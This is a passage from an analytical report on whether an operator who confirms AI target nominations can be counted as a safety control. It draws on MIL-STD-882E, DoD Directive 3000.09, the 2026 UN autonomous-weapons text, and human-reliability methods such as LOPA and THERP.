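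Careless use of the control categories conflicts with this ranking. A program could obtain a lower index by writing an approval procedure and training its crews, which are the least preferred kind of control. However, the program must use analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection to validate the effectiveness of every control it selects. If it lists the operator as a control, a reviewer can ask for the trial that measured how many wrong nominations operators caught.

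### Whether one operator can earn credit twice

The following analysis of the standard's tables uses a hypothetical example. An operator confirms each nomination made by the earlier classifier, which gets 10% of its nominations wrong.

The safety team first counts the operator's confirmation when it assigns the software's control category. It calls the software influential, gives it an index of 3 and skips the analysis of its design and code. The team can count the confirmation again when it estimates the remaining risk. Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), the team completes the required tasks, then uses the results to reassess the risk of the original hazard.

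Suppose that every wrong engagement kills a civilian, and that the team counts mishaps per engagement. Under the standard's example probability levels, a 10% chance is "frequent," and the risk is high. In his 2018 presentation, Smith assumes a nominal operator error rate of one in 1,000. If the team borrows this figure for its own operator, about one engagement in 9,000 will be wrong. The probability then falls to "remote," and the risk falls from high to serious.

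Smith's figure is a modeling assumption about operators who must carry out a predetermined action, which is a different task from recognizing that a nomination is wrong. Under the test used for crack inspectors, an operator would have to catch about 3,000 wrong nominations in a row to demonstrate such a low miss rate. An operator with the 82% detection rate from the earlier example would leave about 2% of engagements wrong, and the risk would still be high. The operator would have to catch more than 99% of the wrong nominations to reduce the risk to serious.

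An appendix to the standard offers an easier way to lower the risk level. Its example criteria, which are not mandatory, rate a software defect as high risk if no independent interlock remains to prevent a catastrophic mishap. The rating drops to serious if "only one independent functioning interlock or human action remains." The criteria do not specify how often the human action must succeed, so a team could claim the lower rating for an operator who catches 30% of errors. If a second person approves the same image, the team might claim a medium rating.

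Considering the operator at both stages is not always double counting. The index determines how hard the team looks for faults in the software, while the risk estimate should include everything that might prevent a mishap. If the team has measured the classifier's error rate well, it can properly apply the operator's measured detection rate to that figure once.

The mistake is to assume that the skipped analysis would have found nothing. The classifier also depends on conventional code, such as the code that prepares camera images. Suppose the analysis would have revealed a fault in that code that raises the share of wrong nominations to 20% in dusty weather. If the operator catches 82% of errors, about 4.3% of engagements in dust will be wrong, not the 2% the team estimated. The team skipped the analysis because it expected the operator to make up for undiscovered faults, but its estimate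 had already applied the operator's whole detection rate to the errors it knew about.

The operator can also affect the risk that the program reports for unfinished work. Unfinished tasks count as a high risk if the software has an index of 1, but only as a medium risk if the operator has brought the index down to 3. A representative of the system's users must formally concur before an official accepts a high or serious risk, but not a medium one. The users could therefore lose their say in whether the risk is accepted because the program expects them to catch the classifier's errors.

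Several provisions make double counting harder. The standard states that the criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk," so a team cannot use a low index as proof that a mishap is unlikely. The definitions of the semi-autonomous and redundant categories call for independent safeguards. The appendix also tells teams to treat insufficient evidence as a risk.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is a guide to applying these rules. It separates assigning the index from the final risk assessment. Before that assessment, the safety team must verify the controls and assess any that failed or only partly worked. A team that follows these steps should discover that its operators catch fewer errors than it assumed.

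Neither the standard's mandatory sections nor its software appendix forbids a team from counting the same operator twice, once when it assigns the software control category and again when it estimates the risk, so reviewers have to check for this. A cautious program could assign the software criticality index as if nobody checked the nominations, complete the analysis as far as the technology allows, and then use the operator's measured detection rate in the risk estimate. If it prefers the less demanding index, it should at least test how much the estimate changes when the classifier is worse than expected.

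### Whether a deliberate shot at the wrong object is a mishap

The procedure depends on a wrong strike being a mishap, which the standard defines as one or more events "resulting in unintentional death," injury or damage. A missile that launches by accident clearly fits. It is less clear whether the definition covers a strike in which an operator deliberately fires at a truck that the classifier has labeled a launcher, because the weapon works as designed and destroys the object the operator chose.

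It seems more natural to call the driver's death unintentional, because nobody meant to kill a civilian, although one could call it intentional because the operator meant to kill whoever was in the vehicle. If the death counted as intentional, the standard would cover a missile that strays into a farm truck because of a guidance fault, but not one that hits the same truck because of a recognition fault.

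The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which supplements the standard, supports this reading. Its example mishaps include "Engagement/firing upon unintended targets," which it lists separately from inadvertent firing. It names mistaken target discrimination as a possible cause. Nagy and Sivapragasam similarly treat delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap in a fictional test case where robots use image recognition to deliver hazardous packages to a particular person. But the guide covers only unmanned systems, so it does not settle the question for a missile on a crewed vehicle or for software at a headquarters.

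The latest edition of the standard, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), comes closer to covering such cases. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, it adds a definition of civilian harm that includes deaths and injuries from military operations, whether intended or not. It also adds civilian-harm requirements to the examples of requirements that a program must identify and document. Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap.

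The change came from a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. The plan covered target misidentification under a separate objective. A safety team now has more reason to consider civilians whom the classifier mistakes for targets, but the new text does not define every death from such a mistake as a mishap.

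If a program decides that these deaths are not mishaps, it could claim that the software's recognition function has no safety impact. The index would then be 5, and the program would not have to do any safety analysis of that function. Wrong nominations would be treated as a performance issue and judged against whatever error rate the program had set for itself.

Army practice shows how this might happen. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes a safety certification, which verifies that equipment is safe for soldiers, and a separate performance certification. A classifier that endangers only civilians could pass the first and be judged mainly under the second. But the paper's example of a hazard analysis includes noncombatants among the people whose losses analysts should consider, so the Army's safety office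 does not look only at risks to soldiers.

### Revisions and guidance on machine learning

The standard's control categories date from 2012, and Change 1 did not add rules for machine learning. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, describes a January 2021 draft of a successor, MIL-STD-882F. The draft's cover letter called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking." The draft was to include a separate criticality index for AI, but its developers had not finished the index.

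Progress since then has been slow. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a joint working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The group still had to recommend whether to revise the standard or adopt a non-government one, and the Air Force would prepare 882F only if a higher council approved a revision. Mutuel, who works in the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command, reports that the office has begun to adapt its software regulation to AI, including the criteria for severity, control and rigor.

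Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a different kind of hazard analysis. Analysts list the actions that people and machines take to control a system, then ask how each could cause harm if done wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. In a targeting system, they would list an operator's approval of a civilian truck as an unsafe action and look for its causes, such as a display that never shows the back of the truck, where launch rails would be visible. This method treats the operator as a possible source of error as well as a safeguard, but it does not provide a detection rate.

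In its advice on machine learning, the Department of Defense guide on unmanned systems recommends that whoever controls the system have adequate information about the mission and that designers minimize failures that defeat several safeguards at once. If the system learns new behavior, the program must validate it before use and should then retest its operators.

The guide also recommends "deterministic checkpoints," points at which a person or software reviews the system's planned action and can stop it. It recommends them because engineers can verify deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. That reason does not apply to a person, who may reject an image in the morning and approve the same image after ten hours on shift. A program that uses an operator as the checkpoint has to test the operator at both times.

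## Policies that require human judgment

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons requires developers to leave room for human judgment in every weapon it covers. Most weapons that can choose their own targets also need approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. A weapon whose operator approves each target does not need that approval, whether or not the operator is good at rejecting wrong targets. But a safety engineer who relies on an operator as a checkpoint needs to know how many errors the operator catches.

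The policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. An official called the January 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change," according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

### What the directive means by human judgment

The Department of Defense's 2023 policy requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The 2012 version used essentially the same wording. The 2023 glossary defines "failure," "target selection" and many other terms, but not "appropriate levels." Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the older text, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the phrase remained unexplained.

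A practical reason to leave the required level of human judgment undefined is that no single level suits both a ship's crew, which may have seconds to stop incoming missiles, and a drone crew watching a building, which may have hours. But without a definition, a program can propose its own level, and a reviewer who thinks that level is too low has no definition to cite.

Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets, and the department can approve such a weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve every strike, although people sometimes describe it that way.

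The requirement also concerns whether operators have the opportunity to exercise judgment, not how well they judge. Two operators may use the same display, with the same picture and ten seconds for each nomination. One rejects 82% of the wrong nominations and the other 30%. The design meets the requirement equally well with either operator, because it allows both to exercise judgment.

### Which weapons need senior approval

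The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes a weapon with a supervisor who can stop an attack, because the weapon will attack if the supervisor does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track, identify and rank potential targets and point them out to the operator. A weapon that relies on operator confirmation is therefore normally semi-autonomous.

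On the most natural reading of the directive, an operator who taps "approve" on a highlighted truck has selected a target. One could object that the classifier made the selection, because the directive defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly lets software identify potential targets, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them.

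The operator also does not have to approve each object separately. They can approve a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. If a classifier gets 10% of its labels wrong and its errors are independent, about 65% of ten-vehicle formations will contain at least one vehicle that is not a target. An operator who approves the formation as a whole has only one chance to notice the mistake.

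Autonomous weapons generally need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

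- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects in a sudden or overwhelming attack
- operator-supervised weapons that attack objects to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

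The exemptions for defensive weapons require a supervisor, but they also limit what the weapon may attack and for what purpose. These limits can reduce the danger to civilians even if the supervisor never intervenes. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has no comparable limits. It covers attacks on people as well as objects, and offensive as well as defensive use, because an operator selects the targets.

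### How an approval step changes the review

A small armed drone could use the classifier from the earlier examples, which gets 10% of its nominations wrong. In one version, the drone attacks whatever the classifier labels as a target. In the others, it waits for an operator, who approves every correct nomination and rejects some share of the wrong ones.

| Version | Detection rate | Wrong engagements | Senior review |
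|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on its own | No operator | 10% | Yes, twice |
| Operator approves everything | 0% | 10% | No |
| Operator catches some errors | 30% | 7.2% | No |
| Operator catches most errors | 82% | 2% | No |

The drone that attacks on its own and the one whose operator approves every target hit the wrong object equally often, but only the first goes to senior officials for review. If the operator rejects 82% of wrong targets instead of none, the share of wrong engagements falls by four-fifths, but the review requirement stays the same.

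A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review but must still go through testing and a legal review. The senior review sets no numerical error rate, so the exemption is not quite credit in the sense of accepting a less accurate machine. In that review, senior officials outside the program must verify before development that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets," and that the test plans meet a standard in keeping with the consequences of an unintended engagement. A program with a weak operator could find both requirements hard to meet.

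The exemption makes administrative sense. The department's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes homing missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use procedures to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. Three senior officials can't review every guided missile, so they can reasonably concentrate on weapons that make a decision people used to make. That is a reason to sort weapons by who decides, but the sorting gives an acquisition authority no information about how often the decision is right.

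A program also can't avoid the review by adding a semi-autonomous mode, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior approval unless its autonomous use falls under another exemption. Acquisition rules must require programs to document any claim to an exemption before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, may not modify a semi-autonomous weapon to attack on its own without specific approval. The directive is therefore fairly good at keeping the operator in place, but it is much less specific about the operator's performance.

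The same approval step can exempt a weapon from senior review and, under a generous reading of the safety standard, also reduce the analysis of its software. If nobody in either process asks for the detection rate, the people in each may assume that those in the other have dealt with it.

### What else the directive requires

Semi-autonomous weapons also need realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The displays and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and show the system's status. The military services must certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and review the training periodically so that operators understand what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions. After initial operational testing, the services must retest weapons that have been changed and watch for new conditions that require further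 tests.

The glossary contains something close to an outcome standard. The directive requires developers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which it explains as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The directive lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and enemy decoys among the causes of failure, so it would be odd not to count a strike in which a decoy fooled both the classifier and the operator. As with the safety standard's "mishap," a program could still argue that the operator did intend to hit the truck on the screen.

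A program that takes these provisions seriously would run trials with trained operators, realistic displays and an enemy trying to deceive the operators, then count the wrong engagements. An acquisition authority most needs that count, which already includes the operators' contribution.

Two weapons can have the same combined error rate but depend on their operators to different degrees. Suppose 2% of each weapon's engagements are wrong. One has a classifier that gets 10% of its nominations wrong and an operator who catches 82% of those errors. The other has a classifier that gets 2.8% wrong and an operator who catches 30%. If a commander then doubles the pace until the operators approve everything, the first weapon's error rate rises to 10% and the second's only to 2.8%. An authority that sees only the combined result cannot tell which weapon it is buying, so testers should also report the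 classifier's share of false nominations and the operator's detection rate separately.

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. A threshold for operators who confirm nominations would fit that description, though the directive does not set one.

### What the test guidebook covers

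The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice. It says testers should plan to measure how people and machines perform together, and it has one section on methods and measures for human-autonomy teams and another on human performance standards. It also recommends adversarial testing and continued testing after a system enters service. But it is only guidance, and its summary says the department's measures for human-autonomy teams are immature.

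The guidebook lists requirements that are "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined" among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is hard to test as written. A tester could make it measurable by requiring, for example, that operators handling 20 nominations an hour reject at least 82% of the wrong ones and no more than 5% of the right ones. The officials who will accept the risk should choose those figures, not the tester.

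The guidebook's scope is a bigger problem for operator confirmation. It covers integrated systems that act independently and physically in the world, and excludes automation of tasks for human-operated systems and "human decision aids that do not physically act." A drone that flies itself but needs an operator's permission to fire is probably covered, but software that shows target nominations to an officer at a desk is not, even though the officer's ability to spot a wrong nomination matters just as much. The department's separate guidebook on AI-enabled systems is a better starting point for that software.

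### Software that only proposes targets

The directive is similarly limited to weapon systems, and it expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. One can therefore argue that it does not cover decision-support systems. For example, a headquarters may use software such as Maven, the US military's targeting system, to build a list of targets that aircrews later bomb, but the software does not carry or release the bombs.

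The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon partly answers the question, since it mentions identifying potential targets and cueing them to operators. If the classifier is part of the weapon system, the directive covers it. The argument for excluding the classifier is strongest when the software serves many weapons and is part of none of them. A weapons program could move the classifier from a missile to a server and send the same nominations to the same operator. The share of wrong engagements would not change, but the directive's requirements for testing, training and displays might no longer apply to the classifier.

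The people who plan a strike must still take feasible steps to verify the target, whatever software they use. But that duty arises with each attack, when it is too late to run a trial of the operators. The US policy on weapons reviews may not cover such software either, so a force could use it to nominate thousands of targets without any of these rules requiring a measured detection rate.

### Faster approval in 2026

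The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made it easier to skip tests by letting a Barrier Removal Board waive test requirements that come from the department's own rules rather than from a statute. The directive is one of those rules, so its testing requirements look open to a waiver unless Congress has separately required the same tests. It is less clear whether the board can waive senior review, because the directive already has a procedure for that, in which one of the reviewing officials cites an urgent military need and the deputy secretary of defense decides.

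Waivers can be justified, because a force under attack may be safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a well-tested one in two years, and some test requirements produce little besides paperwork. But a waiver will usually leave the operator's approval button in place, since keeping it takes almost no effort. The trial that would show how well people use the button takes time, so it is an obvious candidate for removal. Officials can then keep promising that a person checks every target without knowing how many errors that person catches.

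The trial may not take long. To demonstrate an 82% detection rate, an operator must catch 16 wrong nominations in a row, which would take about 160 nominations if one in ten is wrong. A board that waives a two-year test program could still require this trial. The ten-day legal reviews in the counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 make it more important to have such a result ready in advance.

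Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that humans make the decisions. This is a statement about authority, and it can be true even of a weapon whose operators approve everything they see. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, a witness testified that an approval button does not demonstrate control, which seems right. To demonstrate control over errors, a program would need to measure how often operators catch them and prove that a rejection stops the weapon.

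### The argument that oversight rules legitimize bad algorithms

Critics of civilian algorithms have argued more generally against relying on human approval. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child welfare. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions that involve facial recognition.

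Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies expect of them, including correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Second, because the policies assume that people can, agencies may adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unfair to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human reviewer, who is often a junior employee.

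The directive's treatment of semi-autonomous weapons is open to the same criticism. Suppose officials would hesitate to approve a drone that gets one target in ten wrong, but stop hesitating once an operator has to approve each target. They would have no evidence that the operator's approval changes the error rate.

Green, however, studied courts, police forces and welfare agencies, where a judge or social worker often has to predict what someone will do. Many nominations instead concern a present fact, such as whether a vehicle has launch rails, which an operator with a second camera may be able to check. The directive also requires realistic testing and training, so Green's objection is weaker where programs carry these out in full and much stronger where officials waive the tests or the software falls outside the directive.

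Green proposes that governments shift the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to institutions, without banning algorithms or abandoning human oversight. In the first stage, an agency would have to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the evidence is insufficient, or if the algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, the agency should not use it, even with a person checking. In the second stage, the agency would publish the justification and wait for public review and approval.

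The evidence requirement would transfer to weapons quite easily. To rely on an operator, a program would have to submit the measured detection rate, the conditions of the trial and a comparison with a better classifier. Public approval would be harder to transfer, because a published detection rate would help an enemy decide which decoys to build. A congressional committee or the Pentagon's operational test office could examine the classified evidence instead. This is less democratic than Green's proposal, but the program would still have to persuade somebody outside it before the weapon enters service, which is the part that matters most for accuracy.

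### What procedural rules can do without reducing errors

A rule requiring human approval for attacks can be worth having even if it prevents no mistakes, because it has benefits that a detection rate does not measure. Societies decide who may sign a treaty or order an arrest partly to make clear who has the authority, and the same applies to killing in war. If a particular officer must approve each attack, neither software nor a soldier can start one without that officer's authority. The officer can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as a ceasefire that began ten minutes ago.

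Responsibility is the other main benefit. The laws of war impose duties on people and states, not on machines. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, Panama's delegate argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a violation, according to an automatic transcript of *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). Investigators can also use a recorded approval to trace what the operator saw on the display, how much time was allowed and which officer set the pace.

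Procedural rules are also easy to enforce. An inspector can find out in a day whether a weapon fires without approval, but measuring a detection rate takes a trial, and people will argue about whether the trial was realistic. A rule based entirely on measured performance might lead to the operator's removal, since a weapons program could show that its classifier does better alone. Anyone who believes that a person should decide on the use of lethal force, whatever the error rates, has good reason to prefer the procedural rule.

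The argument that operator confirmation settles authority is a strong defense of requiring it, and I see no conflict between that argument and the demand for evidence. But it does not justify counting the confirmation toward the weapon's accuracy, so it cannot excuse a classifier that gets 10% of its nominations wrong.

The benefit of clear responsibility also has limits. If an operator has five seconds and a blurred picture, blaming that operator for a wrong approval puts responsibility on someone who could not have prevented the mistake. More of the responsibility should rest with whoever accepted the weapon or set the pace. An approval rule would serve accountability better if it also required a record of the detection rate the acquisition authority relied on and the name of the official who accepted it.

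### Steps and results in the UN text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 128 states reached consensus on a text in early September 2026.

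Many weapons that rely on operator confirmation may fall outside the final characterization. A draft from earlier in the year concerned systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, according to ThePrint. On the last day of the talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the final characterization depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A specific group of targets means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system picks the objects, the characterization still covers the system.

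The directive distinguishes a formation from a class in nearly the same way as the UN text. But it exempts weapons from senior review based on how the department intends to use them, while the UN text classifies weapons by what they can do. A drone that could attack on its own, but whose operators always keep approval switched on, might therefore count as autonomous under the UN text and semi-autonomous under the directive. The UN approach makes it harder to change a weapon's status by adding an approval step that someone can later switch off.

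The text states the purpose of human control over the weapons it covers as a result, which is compliance with the law of armed conflict. In den Bosch presented the agreed elements to a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and described a requirement of control and human judgment "to ensure compliance" with that law. He added that the text specifies how people exercise control and lists relevant measures. These measures are mostly steps, so the text combines a required result with steps.

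States disagreed about how binding the measures should be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the experts that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It considered all the listed measures a minimum, but pointed out that they set no precise limits, for example on the size of the area in which a weapon may operate, and that some require only that a user *can* do something. The directive's phrase "designed to allow" has the same weakness. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations and wanted states to adapt them to the circumstances. Bangladesh worried that a reference to indirect control could reduce human involvement to something "merely remote or procedural."

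Word order also became an issue. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgment and control," and the later text to "control and human judgment." Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout an operation, citing air defenses that have only seconds to respond. These points about feasibility are sensible, but they also mean that a state could satisfy the requirement with decisions made long before anyone knows which object the weapon will hit.

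A July draft came closer to a performance standard. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes provisions for testing in realistic and variable environments, and a requirement that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable." "Adequately" leaves the error rate open, but the provision does concern how well the system works. In den Bosch revised a related paragraph during the final week. According to a United Nations transcript, he thought it would be difficult to ensure that people understand a system, so he required only that it *can* be understood. His later summary of the final text describes the same requirement for the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. A program could meet this requirement with a system that experts understand but tired operators misread.

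The ICRC also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and prohibiting their use against people. This would have a more predictable effect on accuracy because it leaves fewer mistakes for the operator to catch, instead of relying on the operator to catch more of them. A civilian bus can carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, while a tank is much less likely to become a protected object before the weapon arrives. Earlier drafts had limited targets in this way, but the July draft did not.

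Some governments also made clear that they thought the agreed text changed little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

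The review conference in November did not settle these disagreements. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. Negotiators could still require states to show that their operators catch errors, not just that they have the chance to. That requirement would apply to most weapons with operator confirmation only if the instrument also covered systems that need a person's approval to fire.

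## How nuclear and process safety credit a human check

If negotiators require states to show that operators catch errors, they can borrow from the civilian chemical and nuclear power industries, which have dealt with this problem for decades. Both practice defense in depth, and both have written criteria for deciding when a person counts as one of the safeguards. Their engineers, like those in a weapons program, are tempted to credit a person because any such credit reduces what they must spend on equipment.

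### The trade in a chemical plant

Many companies that handle hazardous chemicals use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts take one accident scenario, estimate how often its cause occurs, and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails.

Suppose the level controller on a fuel tank fails once in ten years, and the tank then overfills unless something stops it. If the company will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years, its safeguards must together make overflows 1,000 times less frequent. An automatic shutdown could do this alone if it failed only once in every 1,000 times it was needed. But if an operator also responds to a high-level alarm nine times in ten, the shutdown can fail once in every 100 times and the company still meets its target. IEC 61511, the international standard for such shutdown systems, requires companies to determine how reliable each one must be, and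 they commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to do it.

A company that buys the cheaper shutdown system is relying on its operator, just as a weapons program does when it accepts a weaker classifier because an operator will check its output. If the operator responds only 30% of the time, the tank will overflow about seven times as often as the company tolerates.

LOPA therefore restricts which safeguards count. According to the Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, a safeguard must be independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other safeguards. It must be able to stop the accident, and the company must maintain it. Somebody must also have shown that it fails no more often than the analysts assumed. The company must document all of this and audit it periodically.

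An operator's response to an alarm usually earns little credit. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, a conference paper, describes a tool for deciding whether a response deserves one credit, which means a failure probability of 0.1. The tool does not cover two credits. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit, while others allow a hundredfold reduction in risk. According to the Process Improvement Institute, one reason for giving none is that human error rates at a particular site are hard to measure. Even one credit may be too generous in practice. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time.

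One credit would be enough for the weapons program in the earlier examples. If a classifier gets 10% of its nominations wrong and operators miss 10% of those errors, 1.1% of engagements would be wrong, which is below the 2% limit. Process safety therefore offers some support for the defense-in-depth argument, provided the operator has passed the tests.

The Process Improvement Institute (2026) has since made a stronger case for relying on people. It points out that instruments fail too, and that a person can recognize a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary plant shutdown. An operator who rejects a nomination uses much the same skill.

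People can also dismiss a real alarm. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes a case from November 1992 in which medical staff were treating a woman with a radioactive source. A radiation monitor in the room began flashing. Three technologists and a physician knew about the alarm, but they decided the monitor was faulty, reset it and sent the patient back to her nursing home. Nobody used the portable meter that would have settled the question. The source stayed in her body for almost four days, and she died the day after it came out. The NRC's medical consultant judged the radiation a probable contributing cause. Counting the four people as four safeguards would have been badly wrong, because they all accepted the same explanation.

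### Checks that share a fault

Many alarms fail the independence test. If a tank overfills because its level sensor is stuck at half full, an alarm that uses the same sensor stays silent, and even the best operator gets no warning. An alarm with its own sensor can earn credit in this scenario.

*Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an industry article from The Petro Solutions, recommends crediting only one alarm per event in most cases, because the alarms usually share one operator and one interface. It makes an exception for someone like a truck driver filling a tank, who hears a separate alarm from a separate sensor and can close the valve on the truck.

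Another of Kelly and Boring's medical cases shows how two careful people can perform a check that is not independent. In November 1991, a physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and programmed a radiation machine from it. He and a resident physician then verified that the machine's printout matched the chart. Because the printout came from that chart, this check could detect only a typing error. After the treatment began, a bystander asked how long it would last. The resident expected about 90 seconds and the physicist more than 400, so the resident looked at the chart again and found the mistake. The question exposed the mistake because the resident's estimate came from somewhere other than that chart.

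### THERP and the five levels of dependence

LOPA largely treats a safeguard as either independent or not, and credits it only if it is. Nuclear engineers have a method for handling partial independence.

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make particular errors and adds those errors to a wider model of how a plant could fail. Sandia National Laboratories' work in the field began in the 1950s with studies of human error in aircraft weapons systems. Sandia later produced the field's most widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presented the method in draft, and the final version followed in 1983.

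An analyst using THERP divides a job into small steps, looks up an error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. A second person's check counts as a "recovery," an action that corrects someone else's failure. The analyst also assigns the checker an error probability, and must increase it if the checker is likely to fail in the same circumstances as the first person.

The checker in the calculations below misses 10% of errors before any adjustment for dependence. SPAR-H, a simplified method derived from THERP, can produce that figure. It starts from one error in 100 for a diagnosis and multiplies this by ten if the person has barely enough time. If the person is also under high stress and has a poor display, the estimate rises to about 67%. For carrying out an action, SPAR-H starts from one error in 1,000, the same rate that Smith assumed for operators in his work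 on the US safety standard. Recognizing a wrong nomination is much closer to a diagnosis, so a program that uses Smith's figure underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten, even in good conditions.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula. In the table, k is the chance that the checker would miss an error if the two tasks were independent. The last column applies the result to the classifier that gets 10% of its nominations wrong, assuming the operator approves every correct one.

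| Dependence | Chance of a miss | With k = 0.1 | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.23 | 2.5% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.8% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

With the same operator and classifier, the weapon meets its 2% limit if dependence is zero or low but fails if it is moderate or higher.

All five formulas have the same structure. Write a for the weight given to complete dependence. Then

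chance of a miss = a + (1 − a)k

The weight a is 0% at zero dependence, 5% at low, about 14% at moderate, 50% at high and 100% at complete. One can think of a as the share of errors the checker cannot catch. In the earlier example of a second camera, a is 20% and k is 10%, so operators miss 28% of the errors.

This structure limits what training can achieve. At high dependence, training that cuts k from 10% to 5% reduces the chance of a miss only from 55% to 52.5%. Even an otherwise perfect checker would miss half of the errors. The program would do better to reduce the dependence, for example by giving the operator another source of information.

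SPAR-H bases the level of dependence between two tasks on whether the same crew performs both, whether they are close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear in between. Dependence is complete if the same crew performs both tasks at about the same time in the same place, and moderate if a different crew performs the second task at about the same time.

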